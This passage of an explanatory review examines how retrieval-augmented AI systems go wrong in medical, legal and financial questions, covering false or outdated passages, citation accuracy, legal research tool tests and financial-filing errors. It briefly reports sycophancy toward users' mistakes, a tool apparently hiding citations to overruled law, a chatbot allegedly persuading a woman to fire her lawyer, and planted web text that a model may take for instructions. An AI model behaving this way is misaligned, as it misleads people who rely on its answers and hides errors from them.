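$$0.901\,q+0.585\,(1-q).$$

A model that always followed the retrieved documents would be as accurate as Claude Opus, the best-scoring model in the test, if the collection were right about 86% of the time ($q \approx 0.86$). It would do better than Claude Opus with a more reliable collection and worse with a less reliable one, such as unfiltered web pages might be. These 2024 models are old, but the tradeoff doesn't depend on their exact scores.

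Newer models also readily repeat errors in the text they are given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 trivia questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the sentence, these models had answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the false answers did not replace a correct one. But in a version that showed the models their earlier answers, GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer to 98.2% of the questions it had first got right.

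Models were less likely to adopt a false answer from a passage when they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, especially if the fact was well known. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false one for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the most famous. One tribunal's filing deadline is closer to an obscure fact than a famous one, so a novice probably can't rely on the model to reject a passage that gets it wrong.

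The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models in the study always gave the false answer when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini gave the false answer 6% to 12% of the time. Two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, gave it 51% and 71% of the time.

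Trivia questions are a weak guide to how a model would treat a full medical guideline, and a bare sentence before a question can reasonably look like an assumption the user wants the model to make. Results also depend on how researchers write the false text. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that they followed one about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the documents, since swapping a single name leaves the rest of the passage at odds with the new claim, a clue that is absent from a fluent rewrite.

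When operators instruct a model to answer only from the retrieved passages, it stops filling gaps, as in Mohammadi's test, but it is also less likely to point out errors in the passages.

### When passages are outdated or disagree

An old guideline is a particularly misleading kind of wrong passage because it is genuine and was once right. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that a superseded guideline was worse than none. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) isolated the harm by counting how often an outdated document led a model to answer wrongly when it had answered the same question correctly without documents. Their 317 questions concern advice and rules that later changed, such as the advice to take vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, and the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies until the Supreme Court ended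 it in 2024.

An outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the models were not told to trust it. When they were told to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Outdated documents also overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers, although the paper's main text does not specify which instruction it received. When the document was current, the open models gave its answer in 97% to 100% of trials. They seem to have followed documents mostly regardless of whether the contents still applied. In a separate test, models sometimes identified a document as out of date but still followed it.

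For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and varied only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, setting it before or after the change. The models adjusted only slightly. When the prompt also specified when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

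The large models could therefore use an expiry date, but they didn't infer one from the publication date. That is reasonable, since a guideline from 2015 may still be in force, but it means someone has to record when each document stopped applying.

Search does little to filter out outdated documents. In *HoH* (2025), search methods retrieved outdated information more than half the time, and those better at finding relevant passages also found more outdated ones. Ahmed and colleagues reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points by ranking recent documents higher, but this method could favour the outdated document when the recorded dates were wrong.

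If the search returns both the old and the new edition of a guideline, the model has to choose between them or report the disagreement. Models tend to prefer the passage that matches their training, according to earlier research that Jeripity Venkata reviews. Soon after a guideline changes, that passage would often come from the old edition.

The direct evidence on contradictory medical sources is weaker. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had five fairly small models answer patients' questions about medicines from research abstracts, then compared the answers with official patient leaflets. Answers based on the most contradictory abstracts scored about 12% lower on word overlap than answers based on the most relevant ones. (The paper's stated average of 18.2% doesn't match its results for the five models.) But about three-quarters of the drop also appeared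 with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of it probably came from the abstracts being less relevant. Word overlap is also as weak a measure here as it was in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' comparison of collections.

### When a passage is planted or plainly false

Some passages are false from the start. Someone may plant a false claim, or text that the model may mistake for an instruction, on a web page for search systems to find. Jokes and satire can also mislead a model, though unintentionally. Wu and colleagues mention headlines about Google's AI summaries telling people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned a joke or satirical page.

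Models reject some false passages. In *ClashEval*, the further an altered answer in a document was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg of olanzapine but not 300 mg, and it ignored a document that gave a man's birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis". Rejecting absurd errors helps, but a dose that is 50% too high can also do harm, and anyone who plants a false document can choose a believable figure.

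Models also adopted the document's answer more often when they were less confident in their own. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o and Claude Opus adopted the false answer less often, but their overall accuracy fell. A curated collection should remove most of the risk from planted pages, as long as outsiders can't add documents to it.

### Citation precision and recall

A citation can fail even when the sentence before it is true. Researchers commonly use two measures:

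- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the sentence they follow, alone or as a necessary part of the evidence.
- **Citation recall** is the share of factual sentences that have full support from their citations taken together.

Suppose the health assistant gives the warfarin patient five sentences and cites passages A to D. (The answer and the passages are invented.)

| Sentence | Cited | Support |
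|---|---|---|
| 1. Paracetamol is the usual choice for people on warfarin. | A | Full |
| 2. Avoid ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. | B | Full |
| 3. Do not exceed the dose on the packet. | None | None |
| 4. Have an extra blood test if you take paracetamol daily for over a week. | C | None: C is about aspirin after a heart attack |
| 5. Get help at once if you vomit blood or pass black stools. | B and D | Full: B covers black stools and D covers vomiting blood |

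Four of the five citations support their sentences, so precision is 80%. Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. If the assistant dropped the citation to passage C, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%, but the patient would have no more evidence than before. A system can therefore achieve high precision by citing very little.

Neither measure tests whether a passage is true, current or applicable to the patient. An answer that repeats a superseded guideline can score 100% on both and still be misgrounded.

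Liu, Zhang and Liang applied these measures to four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, in their 2023 study *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Average precision was 74.5% and average recall 51.5%, so almost half of the sentences lacked full support from their citations. Answers that seemed more helpful often had worse citations. The products have changed a lot since then, so these figures are a historical baseline.

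For medicine, the closest equivalent is *SourceCheckup* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025), which put 800 medical questions to seven models. A language model then checked the statements in the responses against their cited sources, about 58,000 pairs in all, and independent assessments by doctors supported the results. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the statements they were cited for.

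Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. Kim and colleagues' medical experts similarly found that most of the retrieved passages the models cited were irrelevant. If unsupported statements occurred at random, a response with five statements would be fully supported only about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). More than half of the responses were fully supported, so unless most were very short, the unsupported statements must have clustered in some of them. A patient who finds that one answer's citations are sound therefore has little assurance about the next answer.

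All these figures depend on judging whether a text supports a claim, which is difficult when the claim is partly right. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at the research institute RAND tested how well language models make such judgements. The models had to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, meant to capture unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

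Overall, the systems judged between 48% and 54% of the claims correctly, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six equally common categories. These were baseline configurations, and the RAND team recommends testing newer reasoning models. A yes-or-no check is easier, but it is poorly suited to classifying a claim that slightly overstates its source or misreads what a court decided.

### Citations added after the fact

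Suppose the model learned in training that taking ibuprofen with warfarin is risky. It writes this from memory and then cites passage B, which contains the same warning. The citation is correct because B supports the claim, even though the model didn't use B to write it.

In their 2024 paper *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model relied on the source. This is stricter than the definition of a faithful answer, which only has to agree with its passages. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were not faithful in this sense.

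A patient who opens passage B will find the citation equally useful whether the model took its answer from B or from memory. But if the operator replaces B with a new edition that reverses the advice, a model that answers from memory may repeat the old claim and cite the new edition for it.

Readers can't tell from the answer alone whether the model used a source, so van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer (for instance, that Kampala is the capital of Uganda) and once with a document that contained an irrelevant fact. They instructed the model to cite the document only for information that came from it. After writing "Kampala", the model could open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop.

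The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the same place in the other, a method called activation patching. If $d$ is the strength of the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop, the effect of a copied part is

$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}}-d_{\text{irrelevant}}}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and 1 after the researchers copy one part from the first run into the second. The score is then 3/6 = 0.5, so copying that part restored half of the difference.

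Many parts of the network affected whether it cited the document. An important early step occurred at a name that appeared in both the document and the question, in this case "Uganda". The internal values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to matter a great deal if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document. When the researchers made the parts that favoured citation 20% stronger, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, and the accuracy of the answers barely changed.

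Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shortcuts such as matching names, and that it may happen in parallel with writing the answer. Such shortcuts could explain why a health assistant cites a passage on aspirin for a claim about paracetamol, since the passage and the claim are both about painkillers and people on blood thinners.

The study tested one small model, mostly with a single document, and did not trace how the model produced the answer itself, so it is an inference that the two processes are separate. The model cited documents far less accurately when given several. On 6,808 questions that required combining facts from different documents, it cited exactly the right ones 0.1% of the time, and 2.4% of the time after the same amplification. Both figures may be somewhat too low, because the scoring missed citations in unexpected formats, such as "from Document 1".

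## Deciding which law applies

A legal answer can cite a real court decision and quote it exactly but still mislead the reader if the decision doesn't govern their case. Lawyers call a text an authority if a court will follow it, which depends on where and when the text applies, which court wrote it, how later courts have treated it, and whether the words are the court's own ruling. The passage a search returns often includes none of this information.

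### How a genuine source misleads

In 1992, in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the US Supreme Court told judges to strike down state abortion laws that placed an "undue burden" on women before the fetus was viable. In 2022 it overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and courts now apply a test that states can pass much more easily. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give an answer on this subject from Lexis+ AI, a research tool that LexisNexis sells to lawyers. The tool still applied the undue burden standard. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, and relied on that opinion's description of *Casey*. (This was a pilot question, which the researchers left out of their scored results.)

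LexisNexis's own citation checker even showed a positive symbol for *Reynolds*. Such checkers warn lawyers when a later court has overruled a case, but the warning applies to the case as a whole, and *Reynolds* was still valid even though it described a rule that no longer was. A tester could confirm that the link worked and that the case existed, was still valid and contained the rule, even though the answer was wrong.

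The main test produced many related errors. The examples below come from Lexis+ AI and a competing Thomson Reuters tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research ("Westlaw").

| Problem | What the tool answered | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong statute** | Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline from a case about tax court deadlines. | Different rules set the two deadlines. |
| **Overruled case** | Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law, and cited *People v. Lopez* for it. | *Lopez* is the case that overruled *Arturo D.* |
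| **Rank of court** | Westlaw answered that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. | A state court cannot do that, and the Nebraska opinion didn't even cite the decision. |
| **Argument taken for a ruling** | Westlaw answered that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional. | The defendant had argued this, and the court had rejected the argument. |
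| **Statute struck down** | Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land, and cited a case. | In that case, Missouri's supreme court had struck the law down. |

It is easy to mistake an argument for a ruling in a court opinion because judges write every part in the same formal prose. Only the holding, the court's answer to the legal question before it, binds later courts. The opinion also sets out the facts, the law under challenge, each side's arguments and often the lower court's decision. If software splits the opinion into short passages, one passage may contain a party's argument and the next the court's reasons for rejecting it.

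Which law applies also depends on place and date. Each regional federal appeals court in the United States binds only the courts in its own region, or circuit, and circuits often disagree. Another Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, answered that in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, the law could stop a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun. That was wrong at the time, and the article the tool cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban unconstitutional in 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, a few months after the researchers asked, which made the answer correct.

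Searching by similarity makes these errors more likely. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case by a different judge. They suspect the search matched the plaintiff's surname, Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short opinion. A question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts, led to a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

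Sometimes the legal issue has to be identified before the search can find the right law. One bar exam question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the real issue was negligence. A lawyer would identify the issue before searching. A novice can describe the crash but probably can't name the issue, so the tool would have to identify it alone.

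Statutes are easier to search than court opinions because they are divided into numbered provisions. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-DC*, wrote a test of 2,475 questions about Chinese business law. They got better results from a system that indexed whole provisions as well as ordinary passages and then reranked what it retrieved. But irrelevant passages in the search results could still lead a model to cite the wrong provision.

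### Testing three legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues preregistered their test, which means that they recorded their questions and plan before running it and so couldn't favour questions that the tools happened to fail. There were 202 questions in four categories:

- **General legal research (80 questions).** These asked about rules, doctrines, the treatment of one case by another, and problems from bar exam practice.
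- **Place and time (70).** These covered points on which circuits disagree, recent changes in the law, and the local rules of particular courts.
- **False premises (22).** The person asking has misunderstood the law.
- **Factual recall (30).** These asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion or when a court decided a case.

The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI by hand. For comparison, they also gave the questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. They tested Westlaw in late May 2024 and the others in March and April.

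Legal experts on the team then scored every answer. They labeled an answer accurate if it was correct and grounded, incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but cited nothing for its main claims, and hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They were lenient in counting an answer as correct if what it said was right but didn't fully address the question. An additional scorer, who worked only from the written instructions, re-scored 48 answers and chose the same label 85.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.77, about the same as Kim and colleagues' experts reached when judging the relevance of medical passages.

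| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

The last column follows from the others. If $h$ is the hallucinated share and $i$ the incomplete share, then the rate among complete answers is

$$\frac{h}{1-i},$$

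which for Ask Practical Law AI is 0.17/0.38, or about 45%. (The inputs are rounded, so the results could be off by a point or two.)

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to only about 77 of the 202 questions, and roughly 34 of those answers contained a hallucination. A person who has just received a complete answer needs to know how often such answers contain hallucinations, and that rate was more than twice as high as for Lexis+ AI. Frequent refusals can therefore make a tool look more reliable than its answers are. The researchers attribute the refusals to Ask Practical Law AI's collection, which held articles by the company's own lawyers instead of cases and statutes.

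Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers contain more claims that could be false, which may partly explain why Westlaw hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI. Length can't explain the result for Ask Practical Law AI, whose answers were half as long as Westlaw's but contained hallucinations about as often.

Over the whole set, all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. But when only the questions each tool answered are counted, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The comparison was also a little unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Those instructions make a model that can't look up cases more likely to invent them.

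The researchers deliberately made the questions hard, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers encountered hallucinations in daily work. The rates are also out of date, because LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test and language models have improved greatly since 2024. A later comparison, *Evaluating AI in Legal Operations*, found that Lexis+ AI did better than ChatGPT-4, Copilot, DeepSeek and Llama 3, though all five still hallucinated. The 2024 results are now more useful for showing how legal retrieval fails than for predicting how often a current product will fail.

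### Where the errors came from

Each commercial tool listed the documents it had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare them with the answer to look for the likely cause of each hallucination. They couldn't see exactly which text the model had received, so they partly inferred the causes. Some hallucinations had several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
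|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor retrieval:** the search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| **Inapplicable authority:** the source was from the wrong place, court or statute, or a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| **Reasoning error:** the model misread or misapplied a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| **Sycophancy:** the model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

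Lexis+ AI's errors most often came from the search, while Westlaw tended to find useful documents but misstate their contents, so a better search would have prevented relatively few of its errors. Westlaw cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of its holding. It also stated that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the opinion was only describing an announcement by the game's owner.

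Westlaw may also have made some errors harder to find. One of its answers added an exception to a legal rule without citing anything. The exception's wording appeared only in the search results, in a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The researchers suspect that the tool adds citations after it writes the text and leaves out any case that its checker flags as overruled. If so, the answer keeps the overruled law but omits the citation that would have helped the user find the error.

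The low figures for sycophancy are surprising. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which Magesh and colleagues considered a particular risk for lay people, who may ask about a right that doesn't exist. For example, when asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate a person's right to due process, Lexis+ AI answered that only intentional interference can, and cited cases.

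This is weak evidence that such tools handle novices' misunderstandings safely. The category had only 22 questions. Ten reversed a real holding, for instance by asking for a Colorado case that awards attorney's fees to people who represent themselves. Ten more were absurd, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. The other two concerned the fictional judge. A tenant's mistaken belief about notice periods is much more plausible than the sunlight claim, so a model is less likely to detect it. For this category alone, the scorers also counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

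### What the vendors promised

Before the study, LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its retrieval-based tool, and a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Neither company supported its claims with clear evidence, according to Magesh and colleagues.

Whether a tool hallucinates depends on how "hallucination" is defined. If it means only an invented case, then a tool whose links all lead to real documents is free of hallucinations, and the answer that applied *Casey* after *Dobbs* counts as a success. A tool could meet this standard by citing the same real case in reply to every question. Lexis+ AI may not have met even this standard, since one user reported in 2024 that it had cited cases from 2025.

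Both companies disputed the first version of the study, which did not yet include Westlaw's tool. Law360, which LexisNexis owns, reported their replies in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Jeff Pfeifer, the chief product officer of LexisNexis for North America and the UK, said the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". He added that users can tell the tool could not validate a citation when it appears without a link. A missing link can help users spot invented cases, but it could not have warned them about *Reynolds*, because the link to that case worked.

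Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. A spokesperson told Law360 that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". The objection was partly fair, because a collection without cases or statutes was bound to leave many questions unanswered, but that doesn't explain why so many of the tool's answers were wrong. The researchers had also asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company let them test it after the first version of the study came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated on a third of the questions, about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

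LexisNexis worded its claim more carefully when it later released the second generation of Lexis+ AI, writing that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free." A lawyer may understand how little that covers, but a novice could easily think it means the legal advice is right.

### Law students with a retrieval tool

Magesh and colleagues scored the tools' uncorrected output. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured the work that people with legal training produced with AI. They ran a randomised trial in which 127 upper-level law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan completed six assignments, such as writing to a client, drafting a memo and analysing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview, a general reasoning model from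 OpenAI, and two with Vincent AI, a legal RAG tool from vLex (Law Quadrangle, 2025).

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the results of an earlier version of the paper. On four of the six assignments, Vincent AI raised the quality of work by 8% to 15%, and o1-preview raised it by 10% to 28%. Vincent AI also cut the time needed by 14% to 37% on five assignments. The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%. Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed.

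Across all the assignments, the researchers found three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, four in work done without AI and eleven in work done with o1-preview. If every student finished, there were about 254 assignments in each group, so fewer than 2% of those done with Vincent AI contained a hallucination.

vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) announced that Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations than humans, but that claim rests on a difference of one. (The same release mentions a comparison by the testing company Vals, in which Vincent AI matched or beat lawyers' accuracy on four of five tasks.) Schwarcz and colleagues conclude only that it "avoids introducing more hallucinations". vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the study.

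These counts are far below the rates in the Stanford-led test, but the two studies measured different things. They used different products and tasks, and the students could check a case and remove a false claim before handing in their work. The students also knew that a case can lose its authority. The trial is good evidence that a retrieval tool can help someone with legal training without adding errors, but it can't show what happens when the user has no legal training.

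A later trial with about 100 law students tested whether relying on AI weakens that training. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, using AI in the early stages did not reduce students' later understanding of the underlying legal principles.

### People without lawyers

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell their tools to lawyers, so people without a lawyer mostly use general chatbots, unless their court runs its own chatbot. The studies of people without lawyers therefore show how AI in general affects them, and none of these studies measures how reliable a legal RAG tool is.

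In JUSTICE's British survey of 3,287 people, 233 had used a chatbot for a legal dispute, and only 6% of those had relied on it alone. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources of help, including family, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for the other respondents. This gives them more chances to discover a mistake, although relatives and search engines may also fail to identify which law applies.

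Chatbot users were less likely than other respondents to have asked a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%). The survey can't show whether the chatbot replaced a solicitor or whether people used it because they couldn't afford one. Some used it to check on a lawyer they already had. Seventy-seven people shared their chatbot conversations, but JUSTICE has yet to assess whether the replies were correct or whether people acted on them.

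Court records come closer to showing consequences. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. The share involving someone without a lawyer stayed at about 11% for almost two decades, then began to rise after 2023 and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs.

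The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. Fields that demand sustained expertise, such as patents, hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if chatbots had made it easier to write a complaint. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, in about 2.8 million federal filings, and the rise persisted after adjusting for earlier trends.

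Shah and Levy also ran software that detects AI-written text on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers and under-represented people without lawyers, so the share among self-represented people may well be higher. Shah and Levy do not claim that AI caused the rise in cases, because everyone gained access to the chatbots at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

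More people are going to court without a lawyer, but they are not winning more often. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI arrived and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. A 2018 study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* found that self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017.

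Although the percentages were stable, the number of cases roughly doubled, so settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter and more people obtained something. Judges also dismissed more than 2,500 cases a quarter, up from about 1,200, and the people who brought those cases had spent time on them and usually paid a $405 filing fee. AI may have improved some people's complaints while encouraging others to bring weak claims, and the two effects could cancel out in the overall percentages.

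AI-written complaints could also have done noticeably worse even though Shah and Levy found that overall outcomes barely changed. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* mentions data suggesting that courts dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often than others. If AI wrote a fifth of self-represented people's complaints and courts dismissed those 10 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only two points, less than the change that Shah and Levy observed.

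Some of the harm is easier to see in court cases. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that courts have fined at least 24 self-represented people in the United States. It also cites a database that recorded 52 rulings on improper AI use in February 2026, up from two a year earlier. In one lawsuit, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled.

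Many of the known problems involve invented cases, which an opposing lawyer can expose by looking up the citation. A retrieval tool with working links should prevent most of these. The same check would not catch an overruled case or a losing party's argument cited as law, so the number of court rulings on such errors is probably a poor guide to how often people without lawyers rely on the wrong authority.

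## Figures, dates and personal circumstances in financial questions

Much of the difficulty in law is deciding which text applies. Financial questions share this problem because tax rules differ by country and year. Their answers are often numbers, and a wrong number looks no different from a right one. The correct answer may also depend on facts about the person asking, such as their income or savings, which no document in the collection contains.

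### Similar filings and divided tables

Listed companies in the United States file an annual report (10-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission and a shorter report (10-Q) after each of the first three quarters. Companies reuse much of the wording from one filing to the next, so last year's passage on revenue may match a question almost as well as this year's. The company's name and the year would identify the right passage, but a passage cut from the middle of a report may contain neither. Developers can label every passage with its company and period and restrict the search to matching labels if the question specifies both.

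Early systems were very bad at finding the right part of a filing. Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* (2023) contains 10,231 questions about 40 US public companies. On a sample of 150 questions, GPT-4 Turbo with a searchable database of filings gave 29 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and left the other 101 unanswered, according to Fortune (2023). Meta's Llama 2 also got 29 right, but 104 wrong. So 41% of the answers GPT-4 Turbo gave were wrong, and 78% of Llama 2's. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 Turbo reached 79% accuracy when the prompt contained almost the whole report, so the system didn't have to search for the right passage.

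Software can also easily damage tables when it splits a document. The years and the words "in millions" are usually at the top of a table, so a passage with only the lower half contains numbers without a year or unit. A footnote that changes what a figure includes may be on the next page. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system for tax documents that rewrites each row as a sentence repeating the column headings. In an invented example, the row "Net sales 412 388" would become "Net sales were $412 million in 2025 and $388 million in 2024". Shanivendra doesn't let a model summarise tables before the search, because a summary can drop a qualification and makes it harder to trace the answer to the original.

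### The right line but the wrong number

A model can misread a page even when the search has found the right one. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by 45 large US companies. Ten open models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, received three pages for each question. For 875 of the questions, one of the pages contained the answer. The models had to give the number, its scale, the page and an exact quote containing the number. Software then checked whether the quote was on the page and the number was in the quote.

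With no further help, the models answered between 17.1% and 82.7% of the 875 questions correctly. On average, they did best on current figures in the main financial statements (79.2%) and much worse on figures for separate parts of a business (46.0%) and numbers in running text (41.4%).

Of the answers to these questions that passed every check, about 5% were wrong for the most accurate model, Qwen3.5-9B, and about 32% for the least accurate, OLMo-3-7B. The ten models made 944 such errors in total. In 57% of them, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, for example thousands instead of millions. In another 30%, the model took a number from the right line but the wrong column.

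One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which contains four figures, and answered −2,874 (in millions). The right answer was the next figure, 3,145. The filing is probably from 2026 and shows the same nine months of both years side by side, so the model seems to have taken the figure for the wrong year. A novice who followed the citation would find the quoted line in the filing.

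Giving the model a second attempt when an answer failed a check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points. But it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it significantly increased that number, because a model can search for a line that contains its wrong number. Letting models reason at length before answering did reduce these errors for all five ranked models that offer it, in one case from 110 to 61 per 1,000 questions.

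Larger models presumably misread fewer columns, but a table's layout can still affect their accuracy. *Bad Genius* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about US Treasury Bulletins. Adjusting the instructions and tools around the model raised its score by 8.2 percentage points. When the researchers put the retrieved text into a different table format, the same adjustment lowered the score by 5.1 points. They suspect that the adjusted system relied on units and notes being in their usual place. A later version, designed to handle such changes, scored 68% to 69% with both formats.

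The model often also has to calculate with the figures it finds. Suppose a company's quarterly sales rose from $388 million to $412 million over a year, which is growth of 24/388, or 6.2%. If the model instead compares $412 million with the previous quarter's $405 million, it gets 1.7%. Both results are plausible, and checking the arithmetic with a calculator won't reveal that the model used the wrong quarter.

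The strongest models still make this kind of error. In *DeepFinance*, Sonwalkar (2026) tested AI agents on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the experts' criteria. Leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that mattered to the decision but did not act on it.

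### How far newer models have closed the gap

The testing company Vals AI has tracked AI models' progress on financial research since 2025. The first version of its test, *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025), gave models 537 questions written by financial experts, along with Google and a search tool for SEC filings. An easy question asked for a company's quarterly revenue, and a hard one asked how much Amazon could afford to spend on acquisitions. A language model graded each answer point by point against the expert's.

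OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 46.8%, and took about three minutes per question, compared with almost 17 for a human expert. Models that searched more tended to do better. Llama 4 Maverick searched little and tried to extract information from documents that did not exist.

Vals AI has since revised the test three times and reports the later results in *Finance Agent v1.1*, *Finance Agent v2* and *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*.

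| Version | Date of results | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2025 | o3 | 46.8% |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% |
| 2 | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% |

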